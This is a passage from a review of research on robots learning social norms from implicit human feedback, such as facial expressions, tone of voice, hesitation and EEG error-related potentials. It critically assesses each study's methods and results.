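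In a test with ten new viewers, the taxi updated its estimates and its driving as they watched. It earned more than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it finally rated a ranking that leads to optimal behaviour as the most likely. Guessing would achieve this about a third of the time, if both rankings that put passengers first are counted as successes. The taxi gave a high probability to passengers being best in only three sessions.

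The pandemic forced the researchers to run this test in people's homes, with friends as viewers. Nobody was paid, and unlike the original participants, the viewers had not driven the taxi themselves first. Cui and colleagues suspect that these conditions made the results worse. The results also suggest that the network had learned more than how people look when they win or lose money, since these viewers had none at stake. But friends may have wanted the experiment to succeed, and may have reacted more openly than strangers would.

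Fourteen of the original participants had also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. It earned $2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 for putting in anything else. The researchers used the network trained on Robotaxi to score how positive people looked, and averaged the score over each run. They then pooled the viewers' scores to rank the eight runs, and this ranking correlated with the true one at a tau of 0.70.

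This is the most encouraging result for learning norms. The network had never been trained on reactions to a robot arm, and pooling suits norms because a group shares them. The participants watched in an isolated room, so they couldn't copy each other's expressions as people in a corridor can. But all of them had supplied training data for the network, and there were only eight short runs.

### Why a payout is not a norm

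These experiments used money as the ground truth, and a viewer's interests matched the taxi's, so the network learned how people look when something they have a stake in goes well or badly. Someone waiting for a parcel may look pleased when the delivery robot pushes through a queue and arrives early, while the people in the queue look annoyed. A robot trained on the recipient's face would learn to push through queues. If it used the faces in the queue instead, it would still have to find out whether those people thought it had broken a rule or just disliked waiting longer.

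The researchers also tried to predict several quantities other than the reward, including whether each move was the best one available. Judging whether a move was the best one is closer to judging conduct, because a good move can precede a bad outcome. None of these attempts did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect timing was the problem, since two consecutive moves can have different labels while the viewer's face barely changes. People disapprove of acts as well as outcomes, so a robot that learns norms would need to solve this problem.

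Robotaxi also registered exactly when it had hit something, so the network only had to classify that event as good or bad, not detect it. A robot that breaks an unfamiliar rule has no such marker, because it registers only that it has driven down a corridor.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their viewers gave the agent their full attention, whereas people in everyday settings are usually busy with something else. They also warn that others could use the method to read people's reactions without consent, and that people who know a robot adapts to their faces could manipulate it. For example, someone in a hospital might scowl at a robot to make it get in other people's way.

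### Faces that teach on purpose

Facial expressions are easier to read when people use them deliberately to teach. In *Facial feedback for reinforcement learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 people train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario using TAMER, a method in which the agent learns from a person's judgments of its behaviour. A neural network predicted from the trainers' faces whether their feedback was positive or negative. Its predictions were more accurate when the researchers had told trainers to use facial expressions, and also when trainers competed with each other. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

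That study used the trainer's deliberate verdict as the correct answer, which is a cleaner label than a payout. But bystanders who dislike what a robot is doing have not chosen to give a verdict, and nobody has asked them to exaggerate their reactions.

*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016) gives an idea of how much less clear facial reactions are when people aren't trying to teach with them. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time, without knowing that the researchers were interested in their expressions. The table shows how often, on average, each reaction occurred while the robot performed the moves for one limb.

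| Reaction | Correct performance | Performance with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Frowns were about two and a half times as common during mistakes as at other times. If a frown multiplies the odds of a mistake by about that much, it is far weaker evidence than the signal in the invented corridor example, which multiplied them by ten. Head shakes seem to be much stronger evidence than frowns, but they were rare even during mistakes.

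Hayes and colleagues describe smiles and nods as typical responses to correct dancing, yet both were about twice as common during mistakes. Some participants seemed amused by the robot's first mistake and annoyed by later ones. Some mistakes were also extra moves, which gave people more time to react. The rates are imprecise because the study had only 11 participants, but like the Robotaxi recordings, they give a robot little reason to take a smile as approval.

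### Combining faces with what people say and do

Kathleen Candon, a researcher at Yale University, initially hoped to teach robots from implicit feedback alone. For a study in her thesis, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), she recorded 194 people by webcam as they played the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game the partner came over to help early, and in the other it first cleared its own side of the screen. She then used models to predict whether each person preferred early help, late help or neither.

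Always choosing the most common answer gave an F1 of 0.25. The best model that used only survey answers about each game reached 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised the best score to 0.56, and adding information about the game raised it to 0.60. Candon tested every model on people whose data was not used to train it, which Cui and colleagues did only in their informal test with friends.

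The gain from faces is small and may be overstated, because Candon tried many ways of summarising the facial data and reported the best result for each type of model. This gave the versions with faces more chances to do well by luck. One of the four types did worse with faces than without. Every model that used faces also had the survey answers, including how much the person liked the partner's behaviour, so the results don't show what a robot could learn from faces alone.

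In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who suddenly looked confused and upset just after losing her first life in the game. Her expression could easily be mistaken for a reaction to her partner, and a network like EMPATHIC's, which takes only the face as input, cannot detect the lost life. Candon says such cases showed her how hard it was to rely on implicit feedback alone, and she turned to combining it with explicit feedback.

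Explicit feedback is also incomplete. In another of Candon's studies, 72 people played Space Invaders beside a small robot and could press a key to praise or criticise it. Half of them pressed a key about four times a minute or less, and 83.5% of all presses were praise. The robot may have deserved the praise, but if people are reluctant to criticise a robot openly, their frowns could reveal dislike that they don't report with the keys.

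People's faces may also become less informative over time. In the same recordings, players' faces were more active when the robot visited their side in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot also changed its strategy between those games, so familiarity is not the only possible explanation. In a separate experiment, a robot photographed 40 people. Their expressions faded slightly over 24 of its actions, although they became livelier within each short series before a photograph. A robot that treated every blank face as contentment might conclude that people had accepted one of its habits when they had only stopped reacting to it.

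Candon's most recent method, PIE, combines implicit and explicit feedback but doesn't use faces. A person and a robot make pizzas together, and the robot treats the person's actions as evidence of their preferences. Someone who adds cheese before sauce probably wants the robot to pass the cheese first. The person can also press a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. The program looks for the preferences that would make the person's actions and button presses most likely.

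In simulations, combining both sources clearly beat using either one. With 21 people, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.85 for the combination, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for buttons alone, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot was also learning one person's preference among several permitted ways of making a pizza, so another cook could have chosen differently without breaking any norm.

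### Models that describe what they see

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) applies a related approach to chatbots, using a model that judges a chatbot's answers from people's eye and mouse movements. The model needs these signals for every answer, so it can't judge a new one until someone has read it. EMPATHIC's taxi, by contrast, could keep looking for passengers after the viewer had left, because it had formed a belief about passengers from the viewer's reactions.

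Some recent robotics work still trains classifiers on facial measurements, such as *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), whose models recognised repeated errors but were not tested on unfamiliar people. Other researchers use vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in words. Such a model can interpret a face in light of the room, the task and the robot's last action, none of which EMPATHIC's network received. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), for example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to interpret people's subtle body language as a robot approached to collect their rubbish. They had it analyse each video five times and told it to use only visible evidence.

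*HRIBench* (2025) tested part of attribution, which is whether such models can tell if a gesture or glance is meant for the robot or for another person. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made basic mistakes on the test. Newer models have since replaced both, so the test is now more useful than those results.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared vision-language models with an older system that combined a facial emotion classifier with an object detector. The researchers used 36 videos of a robot handing people materials for a craft project. Online observers described the emotions they saw, and the researchers measured how closely each system's output matched those descriptions in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 and the older system 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

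Much of this advantage had little to do with emotion. When the researchers made Gemini pick one emotion from a list and name the objects in the scene, as the older system did, its lead shrank, with Gemini scoring 0.81 and the older system 0.77. On the emotion label alone, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The title refers to a common mistake by classifiers, taking a concentrating face for an angry one. Hong and colleagues report that the older system's output was on average 0.43 points more negative than the observers' descriptions, on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.58 points more positive and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.46 points more positive. The researchers count the Gemini results as better agreement, since the observers mostly saw calm or contented people. But a positive bias is worrying in a robot that needs to notice disapproval.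 In one poor handover, an observer saw concentration along with concern and slight anxiety, while both Gemini models identified only concentration.

The observers' descriptions are also a weak ground truth for norms, because the observers recorded what they thought a person felt and never had to decide whether the robot had caused the feeling or done anything wrong.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash on a working robot. Forty people assembled bags of sweets with materials that the robot brought them, and on some deliveries it deliberately stopped too far away. It gave a fixed apology in one condition, and in another it adapted the apology to the emotion that Gemini detected in the seconds after the failure. Participants preferred the adapted version. Because the robot's designers had planned the failure, the robot did not need facial reactions to identify it, and used the detected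 emotion only to word the apology.

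## Tone of voice and hesitation

A robot might hear disapproval from someone whose face it can't see. However, most research on tone of voice has recorded people praising or scolding a robot on purpose. As with faces, these deliberate signals are easier to recognise than the slight sharpness in an irritated person's voice.

### Kismet and the melody of a scolding

*Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a program for Kismet, an MIT robot head that looked like an infant. The program sorted speech into approval, prohibition, attempts to get the robot's attention, soothing and neutral speech. It ignored the words and relied on the melodies parents use when talking to babies, which are similar in different languages. The pitch of praise rises and falls in an exaggerated arc, prohibitions are low, loud and clipped, and the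 pitch of soothing speech falls smoothly.

The program tracked the pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) of each utterance and calculated figures such as their average and variance. The researchers trained it on 726 recordings of two women who often spent time with Kismet, and whom they had asked to express all five intentions. A single classifier that chose among all five was right 79% of the time at best, so they divided the job into stages:

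1. Energy separates soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything louder (94% accuracy).
2. For quiet speech, the smoothness and slope of the pitch help to separate soothing from neutral (80%). For louder speech, average pitch and the variances of pitch and energy separate prohibition, neutral speech and a group that combines approval with attention-getting (92%).
3. Within that combined group, a marked rise and fall in pitch suggests approval (71%).

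The table shows how the finished classifier sorted 371 further recordings of the same two women.

| Speaker's intention | Approval | Attention | Prohibition | Soothing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (84) | 64 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention (77) | 21 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prohibition (80) | 0 | 1 | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| Soothing (68) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 13 |
| Neutral (62) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 52 |

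The classifier was right 82% of the time. It often confused approval with attention-getting, since both are high-pitched and loud, and it mistook some soothing speech for neutral speech. But it caught 78 of 80 prohibitions with no false alarms.

The researchers then asked five other women to praise, scold, soothe and call Kismet, each in a different language. An observer labelled their 266 utterances and rated how strong the message sounded. The classifier detected about half of the prohibitions: 20 of 23 strong ones, 12 of 36 medium ones and 6 of 20 weak ones. It classified most of those it missed as neutral speech. It labelled only one of the other 187 utterances a prohibition, so it was almost always right when it reported one.

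Breazeal and Aryananda could accept these misses because they wanted Kismet to respond only when someone specifically intended to praise, scold, soothe or call it. A robot that learns from implicit disapproval would need to catch the mild cases too. They checked Kismet's classifications against the speaker's intention for the first two women and against the observer's judgement for the other five.

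The women could also see whether a scolding had worked, because Kismet lowered its head and frowned. When Kismet didn't react this way, they repeated themselves, sometimes in a louder or lower voice. They were adjusting their tone to suit the classifier, which an irritated passer-by would not do. Several said they felt terrible or guilty once Kismet looked sad. A robot that looks hurt might therefore receive fewer scoldings than its behavior warrants.

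### Learning from tone

Recognising a scolding changed Kismet's expression and simulated mood, but did not teach it which behaviour to avoid. In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati (2007) used a tutor's prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech) to teach Nico, a humanoid robot, how to wave. Nico could choose among nine waves, which differed in how far and how fast its elbow moved. After each wave, a classifier compared 15 measurements of the tutor's voice with labelled examples of the same person's speech, and labelled the feedback as approval or disapproval based on the closest matches.

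Nico used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each choice will bring. The general rule for updating the estimate is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the choice and r is the reward that follows. α sets how far the estimate moves after each trial, and γ sets how much weight to give the best choice available in the next situation, s′.

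Suppose praise counts as +1, scolding counts as −1, α is 0.5, and only the immediate reward matters, so γ is 0. Two rounds of praise raise the estimated value of a wave from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If the classifier then mistakes praise for a scolding, the estimate falls to −0.125, below its starting point. A smaller α would reduce the effect of such errors but also slow learning.

Nico learned the wave its tutor preferred, and that preference was the ground truth. But the demonstration involved only one speaker, and the classifier was trained on that speaker's voice. Nico also had only nine waves to choose from, so it could have tried each in turn and kept the one that earned praise.

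Feedback after each completed wave is also more orderly than what people give unprompted. Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, recorded unscripted speech to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The speakers were deliberately teaching the robot, but they used intensely emotional tones without being told to. They varied what they said with the robot's past performance and often spoke before it had finished an action. A program that credits each comment to the last completed action would credit many of these early comments to the wrong action.

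### What tone adds to the words

A shouted "No!" expresses disapproval through the word itself, so a robot that understands speech may not need the tone. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what tone adds by limiting teachers to "yes" and "no". Their 28 participants worked in pairs. The teacher watched a character that had to carry a nut across a grid to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The other participant saw only an empty grid, heard the teacher's voice and steered the character. The teacher believed a computer program was listening.

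The researchers told teachers that the program would respond to how they spoke, and asked them to talk as if to a two-year-old, so any expressiveness was at least partly deliberate. Teachers said "yes" more often than "no", much as Candon's players mostly pressed the key for praise. But 13 of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", and only seven used a significantly different pitch for the two words.

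Knierim and colleagues then tested whether tone reflected the quality of each move. Their ground truth was the move's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of a move is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after making move a in situation s and playing perfectly from then on, and V(s) is the total to expect from perfect play throughout. It is zero for the best move and negative for any other. EMPATHIC had failed to predict move quality from faces, and voices did little better. Loudness was significantly related to advantage for three of the 14 teachers, in the wrong direction for one of them, and there was no reliable relationship across the group.

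Even this test could make tone look more informative than it was. The researchers multiplied loudness by 1 for "yes" and by −1 for "no", so the measure also reflected which word the teacher said. A teacher who said both words in a flat voice could still have produced a correlation by saying "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones.

In a more direct comparison, the researchers trained two versions of TAMER, the method from the Infinite Mario study, on recordings of four teachers. One version used only the words, and the other also used how strongly the teacher said them compared with their usual voice. For three of the four teachers, the version with tone chose the best move in significantly more situations, but the average improvement across all four was not statistically significant.

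The team also recorded one person who said "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games. Adding this speech to a program that learned from the person's play raised its average score from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. But the comparison program received neither the words nor the tone, so the words alone might account for the gain.

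In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a simulated robot lifts one of two identical bottles and hears the word "yes" in one of two tones. "Yes!" means that it has the right bottle, and "Yes?" means that it should switch. Their system, HEAR, processes the sound itself and succeeded in 89 of 100 trials. The best system that used a written transcript succeeded in 70, and the same system without any sound succeeded in 48.

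A transcript of identical words should be no better than guessing, so the speech-recognition software presumably preserved some of the tone, perhaps as a question mark. HEAR also differs from its rivals in other ways, which may explain part of its lead. A doubtful "Yes?" is closer to implicit disapproval than a shouted "No!", because only the tone expresses the doubt. Still, the simulation marked which bottle was correct, and the researchers decided in advance what each tone meant.

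Many robots can miss brief sounds because they plan a short burst of movement and carry it out without taking in anything new. On the real robot arm used with HEAR, this left a gap of about 2.3 seconds, long enough for someone to exclaim and fall silent again. HEAR keeps a running memory of the audio, so its next plan can take account of a sound that has already stopped.

### Detecting hesitation

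People rarely hesitate in order to teach, so hesitation fits the definition of implicit feedback better than scolding does. It can be a reach that stops partway, a pause or a wavering answer, and each requires a different kind of detector.

When two people reach for the same object, one may slow down and draw back. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a dataset of hesitant movements that dancers taught to robots, describes earlier work that extracted a characteristic pattern of acceleration from such reaches. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) extracted features of the hesitations people use to negotiate over a shared object. Both lines of work used the features to make robots hesitate in ways people understand. A detector could look for the same features in a person's arm movements, but it would be picking up a negotiation over who goes first, which need not involve disapproval.

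*A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) counts a moment as hesitation if the person is working with the robot, the current step is unfinished and their hand is moving slowly. The score is the time spent hesitating divided by the time spent working with the robot, so someone whose hand is nearly still for 9 seconds out of 60 scores 0.15. The first two conditions exclude coffee breaks and the moments after a step is finished. The researchers interpret the score as a sign of mental effort, but it also includes time spent waiting for the robot to help.

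In *Towards Automated Hesitation Detection During Support-System Enhanced Industrial Assembly*, Joundi, Durnez and colleagues looked for hesitation in people's gaze. In virtual reality, 27 participants each assembled three objects from pieces that a robot arm handed them. With high support, the robot held the piece over the right spot at the right angle. With medium support, the angle was wrong, and with low support, the robot indicated neither the spot nor the angle. The less support people received, the more often they looked back at the instruction screen.

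The researchers suggest that these looks could mark hesitation, but nobody labelled any moment as hesitant, and the only ground truth was the level of support and people's ratings of how difficult each step was. The number of looks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in those ratings (a correlation of −0.22, on a scale where higher ratings meant easier steps). With low support, people also had to check the screen to see where the piece went, so even a confident worker would have looked at it more often.

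The largest of these datasets was made for online programmes that help people change their health habits, and doesn't involve robots. In *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,427 webcam videos from 300 people in Canada. An on-screen character gave each person seven prompts, including one about something they could have done already but hadn't, and another about something they enjoyed but wished they would stop doing.

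Three trained experts marked where people seemed ambivalent or hesitant, and their judgements are the ground truth. They looked for cues in the face, body, voice and words, and for conflicts between them, such as an eager statement in a reluctant tone. The marked passages lasted 4.3 seconds on average. The experts could replay a video, watch it without sound and compare it with others of the same person. A robot that has just met someone can't do any of these things.

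Even so, the experts often disagreed. All three labelled a small sample, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for whether a video contained any ambivalence or hesitancy and 0.41 for which frames did. A detector trained on one expert's labels will therefore learn some of that expert's idiosyncrasies.

The first detectors did poorly on people whose videos were not in the training data. González-González and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision over many levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.20, because about 20% of the test frames carried the label. Models scored 0.21 using faces, 0.22 using voices and 0.25 using transcripts. Combining voices with transcripts raised the score only to 0.26, so tone again added little to the words. Adding faces as well did not help.

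*Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (2026) uses voice and transcript to classify whole videos, so it doesn't have to find the exact frames where hesitation appears. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (2026) describes a competition with a private test set of 152 videos from 30 new people. Competitors don't receive the labels, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

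### Why people hesitate

The main problem is that people hesitate for many reasons, and a better detector would not solve it. They may be unsure what to do next, concentrating on a difficult step or distracted by a message. Someone who stops to let a robot pass may be following a norm about giving way, even if the robot has done nothing wrong.

Suppose people hesitate at 30% of a robot's norm violations and at 15% of other moments. Detecting a hesitation then doubles the odds that the robot has violated a norm. In a corridor where 2% of moments contain a violation, this raises the probability to only about 4%, compared with 17% for the reaction in the earlier example. Detecting repeated hesitations may not help, because a robot whose movements are hard to predict will make people hesitate every time, like the robot with the whining motor.

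Hesitation may be more useful to a robot that asks permission. If the robot asks to clean a room now and the person answers "Well... I suppose so", the hesitation is probably about that request. The robot can offer to come back later, and if it has misread the answer, the person only has to tell it to go ahead.

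## Brain signals that follow a perceived error

Three people felt uncomfortable with Robovie II but didn't move or look away, so its program had nothing to learn from. Electroencephalography (EEG) might work for people like them because it doesn't depend on visible reactions. Electrodes on the scalp record small voltage changes that occur when many brain cells are active together. When someone sees a mistake, the voltage typically dips after about 200 milliseconds, rises at about 300 and dips again at about 400. This pattern, called the error-related potential, follows mistakes by other people and machines as well as one's own. People produce it without trying, so it can serve as implicit feedback.

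The brain's response to a perceived error is faint compared with its other activity, so researchers usually average many trials to see it clearly. A robot that has to react to one mistake can't wait for many trials. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and found consistent evidence that programs can detect the response in a single trial. How reliably they detect it depends on what the person is watching.

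### Calibrating a decoder

*A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) compared the responses of 11 people to a robot and to a cursor. A white square appeared on a screen, and the person pressed the matching arrow key. NAO, a small humanoid robot, then turned its head towards the square, or in a wrong direction in 20% or 50% of trials, depending on the block. In the other version of the task, a cursor moved instead of the robot's head.

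The average responses had a similar shape in both versions but were much weaker for the robot. They were clearest about 260 milliseconds after the movement began. At that moment, whether the action was wrong accounted for 14% of the variation in voltage at the top of the head for the cursor, but 4% for the robot.

A decoder is a classifier that takes EEG as its input. To calibrate one, researchers record a person's responses to actions that they know to be right or wrong, and fit the decoder to these labelled examples. Ehrlich and Cheng averaged the voltage at 27 electrodes over nine overlapping time windows, which ran from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the movement began. This gave them 243 measurements per trial. The decoder multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and reports an error if the total is high enough. The weights come from this formula:

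w = (μ₂ − μ₁)(Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average measurements after correct and wrong actions, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the measurements vary within each kind of trial. Roughly, a measurement gets a large weight if it differs a lot between correct and wrong actions and otherwise varies little.

Ehrlich and Cheng tested each decoder on held-out trials from the person it was calibrated on. It was right 90.6% of the time for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot. With the robot, it detected 66.1% of the wrong head turns and gave false alarms for 29.4% of the correct ones, so a detection was only about 2.2 times as likely after a wrong turn as after a correct one. In a corridor where 2% of moments contain a norm violation, a detection that reliable would raise the probability of a violation to about 4%, no better than in the invented example of hesitation. A detection as reliable as those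 for the cursor would raise it to about 19%.

Even these results may overstate how well the decoder worked. About 330 milliseconds after each movement began, a green or red frame appeared around the square to show whether the action had been correct. The decoder's windows ran to 600 milliseconds, so it could also have used people's responses to the frame's colour.

The decoders did not transfer well between tasks. When Ehrlich and Cheng calibrated a decoder on the cursor task and tested it on the robot, it detected only 34.9% of the wrong head turns. They advise against reusing a decoder for a new task without recalibrating it. This is a serious problem for learning norms because calibration requires examples of known errors, and a robot that doesn't yet know the local norms can't identify which actions violate them. Its designers would have to calibrate the decoder on other mistakes and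 hope it also worked for broken norms.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) used the error-related potential to change a robot's actions. A person wearing an EEG cap sat half a metre from Baxter, an industrial robot, and a light showed which of two targets was correct. Baxter chose a target at random, with a 70% chance of being correct, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. The person silently judged whether the choice was right. If the decoder detected an error response, Baxter displayed an embarrassed face and reached for the other target.

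The decoder needed the exact time the arm started moving, so the researchers fixed a switch to the bottom of the arm. The switch opened as the arm left the table and started an 800-millisecond recording. The program filtered the recording, kept nine electrodes near the centre of the head and compared their signals with the person's average responses to correct and wrong choices. It produced a result within another 10 to 30 milliseconds.

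Calibration took 50 trials, or about nine minutes. The researchers set the decoder's threshold to minimise this cost:

cost = √[0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²]

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of correct choices that the decoder does not label as errors. The researchers gave sensitivity more weight because a missed error could break something or injure someone.

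Five people controlled Baxter in this way, but the researchers excluded one from the analysis, who had been meditating during the task. Another seven people only watched Baxter, in what the researchers call open-loop sessions. The table shows how accurate the decoders were when the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, along with an estimate of chance accuracy, which they got by shuffling the labels.

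| Response the decoder had to detect | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| To Baxter's choice, when the person only watched | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| To Baxter's choice, when the person's EEG controlled it | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| To Baxter's misreading of the EEG, all cases | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| To a misreading after Baxter had chosen correctly | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| To a misreading after Baxter had chosen wrongly | 83.5% | 73.2% |

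With the decoder in the second row, Baxter would have reached the correct target less often than if it had ignored the EEG. There were only two targets, so Baxter ended up at the correct one whenever the decoder was right, which would be 64% of the time. Baxter's own choices were correct about 70% of the time. Live performance was even lower because the decoder had less data to learn from. The researchers had chosen to catch more errors and accept more false alarms, but in this task a false alarm sent the arm to the wrong target.

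The last three rows cover what the researchers call secondary errors, in which Baxter misread the EEG and reached for the wrong target. The person's brain then responded again. This second response was about twice as strong as the first response after a correct choice by Baxter, and its shape varied less from person to person. If Baxter had used it to change targets a second time, it might have reached the correct one about 74% of the time, slightly more often than without any EEG. The researchers tested this only on recordings and left live use for later.

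Bystanders would probably not produce such a strong secondary response. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attribute its strength to the person's active involvement and their knowledge that the robot should obey them. Someone passing a delivery robot in a corridor has not tried to correct it, so they have no reason to notice a failed correction.

### Teaching a robot with brain signals

Baxter used each response only to correct the current reach, not to learn how to choose next time. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) report in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* that error-related potentials are studied less often for learning than for correcting errors. Brain-controlled prostheses usually require people to steer each movement with their brain activity. In an influential early study, *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative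 paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) instead had the device make its own movements and learn from the person's responses to right and wrong ones. After a short training period for the user, the method worked with three devices and several targets. In 2017, Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues used error-related potentials to help a robot learn to recognise and imitate people's gestures.

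Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a harder task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

- The sparse reward counted only successful deliveries and collisions.
- The dense reward also scored how closely the arm followed a path that the researchers considered ideal.
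- The EEG reward added a decoder's output to the sparse reward. If the decoder gave a probability p that the person had seen an error, the arm received 1 − p, so it earned more when an error seemed unlikely.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts with the sparse reward, 54% with the dense reward and 39% with the EEG reward. Most decoders were right between 70% and 90% of the time, and the arm also improved with the weaker ones.

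However, the EEG came from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, in which people watched NAO turn its head, so nobody had watched the arm. Kim, Shin and Lee replayed these recordings during training but do not explain how they matched a response to a head turn with a particular movement of the arm.

The program could have replayed the recorded EEG in two obvious ways. It could have replayed a response to an error whenever the arm did something wrong, but then somebody must already have programmed what counted as wrong, and the EEG only added noise to that judgement. Or it could have replayed the recordings regardless of what the arm did, in which case the reward contained no information about the arm's behaviour and the improvement must have had some other cause. The researchers could have checked by training the arm with shuffled EEG or random numbers, but their comparison did not include this.

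They also suggest that such a system could learn unstated preferences, such as wanting the arm to stay well away from other objects. These recordings could not have contained that preference, because the people recorded had not seen an arm or any objects on a table. Ehrlich and Cheng's red and green frames are also a problem here. Kim, Shin and Lee's two-second windows were long enough to include most of the response to the frame, which may partly explain why their decoders did better than Ehrlich and Cheng's.

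Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings to test how much weight the arm should give to EEG. They changed the reward to:

r = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the sparse reward and α is the weight given to the EEG signal. When the decoder's output is uncertain (p = 0.5), the EEG signal doesn't change the reward. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the arm's reward drops by 0.09.

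| Weight of the EEG (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Performance seemed to improve with a moderate weight and decline with a large one. The researchers suggest that a large weight amplified the decoder's mistakes and made the arm too cautious. That caution would also explain why the arm had the fewest collisions at that weight. But every standard deviation was larger than its average, so the differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence of an effect. The arm collided more often at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without EEG, even though the researchers conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

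The earlier study found the opposite, with the best results at 0.7, the largest weight tested. This may be because the two studies calculated the reward differently. The follow-up describes feeding the recordings to the decoder one after another, which sounds more like replaying them regardless of what the arm did. It doesn't report a test with shuffled EEG either. Both studies suggest that adding a decoder's output to a sparse reward can help a simulated arm learn, but neither shows that the arm learned anything from a person's brain signals.

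### Broken norms, mistakes and surprises

All of these robots made mistakes that the researchers had defined in advance. A more relevant response for norms is the N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after people read or see something that doesn't fit its context. Psychologists first used the N400 to study language, where it follows an out-of-place word at the end of a sentence. They later found that it also follows descriptions of people breaking norms.

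Mu, Kitayama and colleagues (2015), in *How culture gets embrained*, compared brain responses to norm violations in American and Chinese participants, with about 25 people in each group. Both groups showed an N400 over the middle of the head, but the response over frontal and temporal areas was stronger in the Chinese group. This suggested that people from a culture with stricter norms might process violations differently, but a 2022 study of similar size did not find the group difference.

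Salvador, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, ran a much larger study, with usable recordings from 197 Americans and 178 Japanese people. Participants saw the name of a place or situation, then a picture of it, then a word for something a person might do there. For example, singing was normal in a choir performance and a violation in a hospital. After each of the 204 trials, participants rated the behaviour from 1 (normal) to 4 (very violating).

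On average, participants rated behaviour that the researchers had chosen as normal 1.13, moderate violations 2.51 and strong violations 3.33. These ratings make the study's ground truth closer to a broken norm than that of any of the robot experiments. Norm violations again produced an N400, which did not differ significantly between the two countries overall.

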